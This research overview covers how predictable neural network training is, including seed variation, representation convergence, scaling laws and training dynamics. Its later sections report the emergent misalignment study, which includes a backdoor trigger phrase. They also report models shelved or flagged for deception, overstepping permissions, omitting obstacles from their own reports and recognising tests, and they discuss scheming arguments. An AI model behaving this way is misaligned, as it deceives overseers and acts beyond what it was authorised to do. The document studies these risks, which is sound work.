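cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

On a clock face, 3 and 5 sit at 90 and 150 degrees. These angles add up to 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. To add the angles, the network has to multiply signals from the two inputs.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which needs no multiplication. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, or 120 degrees, as does the midpoint between 2 and 6. Doubling that angle gives 240 degrees again. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees, and doubling that gives 600 degrees, which is 240 degrees after subtracting a full turn. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a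 pizza.

On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((a − b)/2)|. This is 0.87 for 3 and 5 but zero for 1 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the clock. Their midpoint is the centre, so it doesn't point to any answer. If the clock has an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite. A network can also use several circles that order the numbers differently, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. The Pizza algorithm can then get every sum right, but the strength of its answer still depends on the difference between the two numbers. Researchers can use this to tell the algorithms apart.

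Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which of two algorithms it learned from the same training data. Some networks ran both in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. The two algorithms have much in common, since both rely on circles and angles, so whether these networks converged on the same solution depends on how finely we describe what they do.

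### Do representations converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) report that networks become more alike as they improve, even when much more than the seed differs. They compared how vision models represent a set of pictures with how language models represent the captions, and found that the match improved with the capability of the language model. They proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and whether they train on images or text.

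If this is right, the data constrain training much more than the seed experiments suggest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree on what the networks are converging to. Recent work shows that the answer depends heavily on how we measure similarity.

One measure counts shared neighbours. For each picture, a researcher finds the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, does the same for the captions in the language model, and counts the overlap. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses degrees of similarity. The researcher makes a table of how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables match.

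Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can score higher on such measures even if they have nothing in common. Wider networks represent each input with more numbers, which raises the CKA score that unrelated networks get by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Width has much less effect on the shared-neighbour measure. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, comparing one layer from each of two unrelated networks gives an overlap of about 1% regardless of width.

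To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set a threshold that random pairings would rarely exceed and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The corrected score is 0 if the measured score is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, a CKA score of 0.40 becomes only about 0.14 after correction.

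They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model, and afterwards it had a correlation of 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall layout. (The correction doesn't undermine the comparison of internal signals by Kwok and colleagues, because each pair of networks there had the same width and depth.)

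Two papers from the past few weeks dispute parts of this conclusion. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction, at any scale, is between relations and distances. For each model, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. The trees of more capable models had more links in common, even after the correction. When the link lengths also had to match, the trend weakened.

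Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared links connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little evidence about the larger layout. They also criticise the correction. In one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

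The agreement on neighbours seems well supported, since it remains after the correction and both critiques accept it in some form. Agreement on distances is much weaker or in dispute. Even strong agreement on neighbours would not determine much of a network's behaviour, because a representation shows which inputs a network treats as similar, while the rest of the network determines what it does with them. McCoy's 100 models all began fine-tuning with identical representations but came to treat "The lawyer visited the doctor" differently.

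### Repeatable but not predicted

Across these studies, separate runs of the same training recipe usually reach similar training loss and overall test scores, and capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar. Individual answers vary more between runs, and on some unfamiliar inputs they differ almost completely. The final weights nearly always differ, and the networks sometimes use different mechanisms.

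Agreement between runs shows that an outcome is repeatable, but not that anyone could have predicted it. All 100 of McCoy's models failed to recognise that "Obviously, the answer is yes" follows from "Clearly, yes." Anyone who had tested one model could have forecast this mistake in the other 99. But McCoy and colleagues couldn't explain it even afterwards, so probably no one could have forecast it before the first run.

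If every seed gave the same result, there would be no aleatoric uncertainty (the kind that comes from chance), but we might still have no idea what that result would be before the first run. We also learn little from repeating one training recipe about how a different one would turn out.

Even with a fixed training recipe, a fairly common outcome may not appear in a handful of runs. If 20% of seeds lead to some unwanted behaviour, there is an 80% chance that it won't appear in a single run and about an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. If ten runs all behave the same way, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of runs would behave differently. With 100 runs, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

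Developers rarely repeat the pretraining of a frontier model, because each run costs so much. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million weights for lack of computing power. It mentions a set of ten runs with 7 billion weights each, but their checkpoints aren't public. Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat, so developers could at least measure how much its results vary between runs.

Variation between seeds does not reliably shrink as models grow. On the same data, the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one. But the larger BERT varied more between runs than the smaller BERT, and in the grammar experiment only the larger networks split, with some scoring perfectly and others scoring zero.

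## What can be forecast about a training run, and what still surprises?

Before a large training run starts, researchers can often predict its final loss quite closely. They also know how to adjust the learning rate for a bigger network, and they can write down the whole course of training for some simplified networks. These forecasts concern aggregate quantities, or networks much simpler than a language model. Developers still learn most of what they want to know about a model's behaviour by testing it after training.

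### Networks that mathematicians have solved

A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, but its training is not linear, because the weights in different layers multiply each other. We can split the table of numbers it has to learn into separate patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. In a table of animals and their features, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one canaries from robins.

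Corlouer and colleagues build on an exact solution that Saxe and colleagues published in 2013. Suppose a pattern has strength s, and let w be the amount of it that a two-layer network has learned so far. Then

rate of change of w = 2w(s − w)

Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, and both start out small. It then speeds up, and it stops when w reaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

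time = ln(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s)

where w₀ is the starting value of w, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Without training the network, we can calculate how fast it will learn patterns of different strengths. With a starting value of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, it has half learned a pattern of strength 3 after about 133 steps, and a pattern of strength 1 after about 345. At step 200 it has learned 98% of the strong pattern and only 5% of the weak one.

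The solution assumes very small steps, inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and layers whose weights start balanced and lined up with the patterns. Corlouer and colleagues extended it to SGD and found that the noise along a pattern peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it, so the noise shows how far learning has progressed. Simon and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the order of learning seems to carry over to them at least roughly.

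But in this example, only one linear function fits once there is enough varied data, so we know in advance where training will end. The theory lets us forecast when the network will learn each part of that function. We can't use it to predict which of several nonlinear functions a larger network will learn.

### Infinitely wide networks

Nonlinear networks are easier to analyse when their layers are very wide, because an average over many units fluctuates little, like an average over many molecules. A network's behaviour in the limit of infinite width depends on how it combines its units.

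Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of n units, divided by √n. If training shifts every contribution by the same small amount in a helpful direction, the output changes by √n times that amount. With a million units, each contribution has to change by only 0.001 to change the output by 1. In the limit of large n, training enters what theorists call the lazy regime, where the units barely change and keep responding to the same features of the input as they did at the start.

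Training a lazy network is mathematically the same as linear regression. The neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input changes the output for another, stays fixed throughout training. Theorists can use the kernel and the structure of the data to accurately predict the network's average error on new examples.

If we divide the sum by n instead, each contribution must change by about 1, however wide the network is. The units then have to learn new features, so this limit is called the rich or feature-learning regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three units. When the experimenters multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly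 moved.

The lazy limit gives cleaner forecasts, but it leaves out much of what makes real networks useful. It tends to overestimate how much data real networks need, and in experiments by Mingard and colleagues it missed functions that SGD found quite often. The feature-learning limit is more realistic but harder to solve. For very deep networks, there are also two natural ways to take the limit of infinite depth, which lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers. Theorists don't yet know which is more important to study.

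The lazy theory may work better for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, so it may be possible to calculate some of fine-tuning's effects from the gradients of the pretrained network. The calculation would still depend on the features that network learned during pretraining.

### Choosing a learning rate for a larger network

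The feature-learning limit helps developers choose learning rates. A developer who doubles a network's width normally has to search for a good learning rate again, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu set out the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, which rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning at a useful speed as the network widens.

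Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes tend to reinforce each other, so the signal into a unit with n inputs changes by about n times the learning rate. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate for the middle layers must shrink in proportion to 1/n. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.0005.

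Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining. This was a forecast about how efficiently an untrained network would learn, but it didn't predict what the network would learn.

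### Scaling laws for the loss

The most successful forecasts of large training runs are scaling laws. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

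L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in training. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite network and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

At the time, DeepMind had a language model called Gopher with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion fragments. The formula gives it a loss of

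1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments needs a similar amount of computation, and its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

The researchers had fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion weights, so this was a considerable extrapolation. They then trained the 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests despite being a quarter of the size.

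The fitted constants are less certain than this result might suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and obtained a different fit, which predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by less than 2%, but E is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the new one, so the predictions would differ more for much larger runs.

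OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main training run began, using only results from runs that each used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. The final loss was very close to the forecast (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

Nobody knows for certain why scaling laws work. Simon and colleagues list several explanations, most of which trace the exponents to the structure of the data, but conclude that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic settings. Researchers therefore have to measure the constants, as physicists measured the heat needed to melt a gram of ice. That figure holds for all pure ice at ordinary pressure, but developers may have to measure the scaling constants again when they change the architecture or the data.

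### The edge of stability

Gradient descent also follows a simple law involving the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In a valley with loss ½aw², where a is the curvature, each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If η is 0.01 and a is 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. If a is 210, the multiplier is −1.1 and the jumps keep growing. The boundary is at a sharpness of 2/η, which here is 200.

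Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. They called this the edge of stability. It is surprising because training should diverge when the sharpness is just above 2/η.

A valley whose width varies shows why it doesn't. Let y be the position along the valley floor and x the position across it, with loss

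L = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

where c is the height of the floor and a is the curvature of the sides. When the jumps in x grow, the term ½a(y)x² grows too, and its gradient pushes y towards places where a is smaller. The valley is wider there, so the jumps die down. Damian and colleagues (2022) worked out a more general version of this feedback.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen and colleagues averaged out the jumps in training and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. This path follows the gradient but is also pushed towards lower sharpness. Simon and colleagues report that these equations match entire training trajectories of realistic networks for several optimisers. Scaling laws don't describe training in this much detail.

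However, the method covers training on the full dataset, while developers train language models on batches. It also needs the starting weights, and finding the end point means following the equation all the way there. That is closer to simulating the run than to predicting where the ice water settles with one line of algebra.

The stability boundary rules out some end points in advance. In the model with output uwx, trained on the input 1 with target 1, the sharpness at a solution is u² + w². At a learning rate of 0.5 the boundary is 4, so gradient descent can't settle at (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25, but it can settle at (1, 1), where it is 2. However, both solutions compute the same function, so ruling one out doesn't help us predict what the trained model will compute. In larger networks, solutions with different sharpness may also behave differently, but we can't predict how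 from the sharpness alone.

### Temperature in a river valley

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues used the same formula for a valley to describe training with noisy gradients. They picture the loss of a language model as a long river valley, where the weights bounce quickly between the steep sides while drifting slowly along the river towards lower loss.

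If the gradient across the valley has random noise with standard deviation σ and the steps are small, the bouncing adds an average of about ησ²/4 to the loss, where η is the learning rate. This amount doesn't depend on the valley's curvature, because a narrower valley keeps the weights closer to the bottom but raises the loss more for a given deviation. The learning rate again acts as a temperature. Lowering it removes some of this extra loss, which helps explain why the loss drops when developers reduce the learning rate at the end of a run.

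The first of the "laws" splits a change in loss into a part from progress along the river, which corresponds to work, and a part from changes in how much the weights bounce, which corresponds to heat. Bouncing also pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley, an effect Liu and colleagues compare to entropic forces in polymers.

These correspondences are exact for a toy model with two variables. Liu and colleagues report that the theory also matches real language-model training qualitatively, and often quantitatively, which makes it useful for planning learning-rate schedules. It applies to a real network only to the extent that the network's loss landscape resembles a river valley. It also takes the river as given, so it can't predict which one a run will follow.

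### How loss can hide a change in behaviour

Suppose one text fragment in 100,000 tests a particular skill, such as a type of chemical reasoning. A model without the skill assigns equal probability to ten continuations, for a loss of 2.3 on those fragments. If acquiring the skill reduces that loss to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.000023. The two fits of the Chinchilla data differ by about 1,600 times that amount, so even an excellent forecast of the loss could miss the change.

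A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn skills one at a time, roughly from the most often useful to the least. If the skills' frequencies follow a power law, the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth power law. On this view, we could forecast the loss very well without knowing which skill the network will learn next. This is only one of several explanations of scaling laws.

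Some behaviour doesn't contribute to the loss at all, such as what Reizinger's transformers do with the string "abaa", so more accurate loss forecasts wouldn't help predict it. Developers also train a language model further after pretraining, so even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss wouldn't cover the final product.

### Are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects many examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

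Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is 20 fragments long and counts as correct only if every fragment is right. If the model gets each fragment right independently with the same probability, steady progress on fragments looks like this:

| Chance of getting each fragment right | Loss per fragment | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
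|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic instead, the improvement became smoother. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

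This shows that a jump on a graph need not reflect a jump inside the network, but it doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. In the experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, the loss itself on the relevant questions split into clusters, depending on the seed.

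A program that is 95% correct may not run, so a harsh metric can be the right one for judging what a model can do in practice. If we know how the smooth quantity translates into the harsh metric, we can still forecast the metric by extrapolating the smooth quantity and converting the result.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on a set of school science questions. Meta used small runs to forecast the model's loss on the correct answers, then estimated its accuracy from the relation between loss and accuracy in existing models. The forecast extrapolated across a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score. OpenAI similarly used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast GPT-4's success on part of a set of short programming problems.

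These successes are well chosen, and the wider record is less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the setup, such as a different validation dataset, could change the trend completely. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models did steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

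Scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to forecast. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 gets the question right if no other option exceeds that, and wrong if one of them has 0.31. To forecast the score, we therefore need to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, as well as that of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this problem in a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

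Developers can sometimes forecast a model's score on an existing test if smaller models' scores on it follow a clear trend. They can't forecast a behaviour this way if nobody has thought to measure it.

### Insecure code and misaligned answers

The best-known example of such behaviour is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained no statements about people, politics or AI.

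The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. On eight open-ended questions the researchers had selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

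The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the effect was, because the selected questions were chosen partly to bring it out. Rates also varied greatly between models. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

Betley and colleagues used several controls to find out what caused the change:

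- They fine-tuned models on secure code for similar requests. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- They kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. The same code had a different effect when there was a legitimate reason for it.
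- They trained other models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied more often than the insecure-code models did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The effect was therefore different from an ordinary loss of safety training.

In another experiment, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present. Someone who tested it without the phrase would have concluded that it was fine.

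Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked researchers how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers did not anticipate this one. An explanation is easy to propose now. For example, people who secretly sabotage code may tend to have other bad intentions, and the model may have learned this association from its pretraining text. That seems plausible, but using it to predict the result beforehand would have been much more impressive.

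### Why the general solution wins

The fine-tuning data fit at least two solutions. A model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, or it could become an assistant that harms users in general. This resembles the choice between two grammar rules in the experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, except that here most people expected the first, narrower solution.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, examined why training tends to produce general rather than narrow misalignment. They used smaller open models and other harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice. They added a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects, which produced models that gave bad medical advice but remained well behaved elsewhere. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, but only with added pressure such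 as this penalty.

The general solution achieved a lower loss on the fine-tuning data than the other, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already given the model an efficient way to represent general misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion, linking the effect to an internal feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

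This result fits the idea that volume influences what training finds, because a solution that tolerates disturbances occupies a larger volume of nearby weights. It is perhaps the most relevant evidence for that idea in language models, because people care about the difference between the two solutions. But Soligo and colleagues had to know about both solutions, and build the narrow one, before they could compare them. The comparisons also come from short fine-tuning runs on small sets of added weights, and the preference could differ in full-scale training.

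### A model shelved after testing

Developers of the most capable models also learn about alignment problems from tests after training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

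By contrast, OpenAI had previously reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who extrapolated from those two models would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve again.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. Training for persistence may therefore also have made the model more likely to overstep its permissions, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this.

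The case is weaker evidence about predictability than the study of insecure code, because OpenAI has not said whether its researchers made any forecast, and some may have suspected a problem during training. But the company was within weeks of a launch, so it presumably hadn't expected the model to fail. It must have known such failures were possible, since its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But it apparently had no way to tell beforehand that this particular run would make them more common.

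OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These omissions increased even though OpenAI had shelved the intervening model partly over concerns about how honest it was about its own actions.

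OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Developers who can't forecast a model's behaviour from its training have little besides these results to rely on.

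## What does the uncertainty imply for arguments about the goals of future AI?

Developers can't reliably forecast how the next model they train will behave, yet people make confident claims about the goals of future AI systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if someone built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task) with anything like today's methods, it would kill everyone. They think this outcome is predictable even though they don't claim to know what the AI would want.

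Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a passage from the book's introduction on how an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go as it melts in a glass of hot water, but "we know where almost all paths lead." Similarly, nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but we can be nearly certain that a ticket will lose.

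The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some outcomes are easy to predict even when the paths to them are not.
2. The more capable an agent is, the more reliably it gets what it is aiming for, even if we can't predict how.
3. If AI development continues, someone will eventually build a superintelligent agent with methods like today's.
4. Nobody can predict what this agent will want, but it will almost certainly not share human values.
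5. With almost any other preferences, it would use the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors.

It would follow that we can predict the outcome without knowing the AI's preferences or its plan.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, uses the chess engine Stockfish to defend the claim about capable agents. We can easily predict that Stockfish will beat us, even though we would have to play at least as well as it does to predict its moves.

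The moves determine the winner, and the rules of chess settle the consequences of every move, but no player can work them all out. Stockfish knows more of them than we do, so when it makes a move that surprises us, we should suspect that we have missed something. Our uncertainty about its moves is epistemic, in the sense used earlier.

Chess ratings turn this kind of forecast into a formula. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

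1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 800 points, this is about 0.99. The formula uses the players' past results, not their moves, and assumes that both are trying to win.

We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess. We don't have this information when we forecast what a superintelligence will do. If a superintelligence wanted people to flourish, the same reasoning that leads us to expect Stockfish to win would lead us to expect people to flourish. We can use this reasoning to predict what a capable agent with a given goal is likely to achieve, but not which goal training will produce.

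Chess is also a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A world with many AI systems and many groups of people might not work like that. Even if the chess comparison holds, the forecast of disaster still depends on what training produces, which researchers have found hard to predict.

### When is the end easier to predict than the path?

Chemists, too, can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when its intermediate states are hard to observe. Critics of the endpoint argument accept this example but point out that strong theory and many experiments support the chemists' predictions. Nobody has made a comparable case that the world would settle into one particular state after advanced AI arrives, regardless of how people develop the AI. Even if we knew that the world would settle, we would need further evidence that the final state had no people in it.

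Defenders reply that forecasts of this kind are common. Climate scientists can predict the climate in 2100 reasonably well, although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. But this example compares an average with a single event, rather than a late time with an early one. A climate model that covers 2100 also makes predictions for 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where it will be next month.

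A radioactive atom is a better example for the defenders. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it will survive for an hour is only 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, so its late state is easier to predict than its early one. But we can make this forecast because physicists have measured the half-life and know that the decay doesn't reverse.

Researchers can often forecast the loss during training, yet the finished model's behaviour surprises them, so an outcome isn't predictable just because it comes at the end. To show that a future AI's goals are easy to predict, Yudkowsky and Soares need some reason to think that nearly all training runs lead to bad goals.

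### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

One candidate is the counting argument. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines it for a danger called scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer understands that it is in training and has a goal that extends beyond the current task. It may hide this goal so that its developers won't change it.

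Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each task. An AI will do well if it wants to collect the coins, wants something closely linked to them, or wants the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happy people over all time, and it would still collect the coins if good performance helped it gain power. So among the goals that lead to high reward, far more belong to schemers than to other AIs. The argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer unless we have a reason to expect otherwise.

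Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it. It assumes that SGD is equally likely to produce any of these goals, but SGD may be more likely to produce one whole type of AI than another. He compares this to guessing where someone will eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If the person prefers Mexican food, they may well choose a Mexican restaurant.

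He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still perform well, so unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument is informal. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, and understands its situation, assuming it was pretrained and then trained with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks.

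Carlsmith also explains why a large ratio may matter less than it seems. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain possible, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio. A very large run may take more than a million steps.

This works only if something in training favors other AIs over schemers. If two AIs behave identically in training, they have the same loss, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might perform slightly worse because they must do extra reasoning, for example to check whether it is safe to stop pretending. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers have from simpler goals, but he isn't sure that either effect is large. The disadvantage could be especially small for models that already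 reason at length before they answer.

### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that similar reasoning would show that neural networks almost never generalise. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, counting numbers with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that fit all the examples is therefore

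19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give arbitrary answers to new problems. If each were equally likely, the chance of getting more than half of the new problems right would be about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. In practice, networks do learn to solve new problems.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for failing on images outside its training set. The resulting networks classified the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Some of them were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

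Defenders of the counting argument can reply that the addition example wrongly treats all functions as equally likely results of training. In the volume tests, simple functions occupied far more of weight space than complicated ones. A better version of the argument would weight each solution by the inductive bias of training and then estimate schemers' share of the total. This correction is fair, but nobody knows what that share is, so the corrected argument doesn't show that schemers are the likely result.

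The fact that neural networks ordinarily generalise well is also only weak evidence that training avoids producing schemers. A schemer would also solve new addition problems correctly, because it performs well on anything that resembles its training. It would behave differently only where it saw a good opportunity to gain power.

Belrose and Pope offer more direct evidence, arguing that the known biases of training make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. But networks can learn sharp changes if the training data contain examples of them, as the insecure-code model with the trigger phrase did. We don't know how often training would produce such a change without those examples.

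### Why equal weights work for molecules

The strict counting argument and the addition example both rely on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The main problem with this principle is that the probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a classic puzzle about chords, which are straight lines joining two points on a circle. The probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

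We have the same problem with an AI's goals. Carlsmith considers four types of AI that would perform well in training, and schemers are one of them. If we give each type equal weight, the probability of a schemer is 25%. If the two possibilities are "schemer" and "not a schemer", it is 50%. If we give equal weight to every individual goal, it is close to 100%. (Carlsmith's own estimate of 25% is a matter of judgement and doesn't come from dividing by four.)

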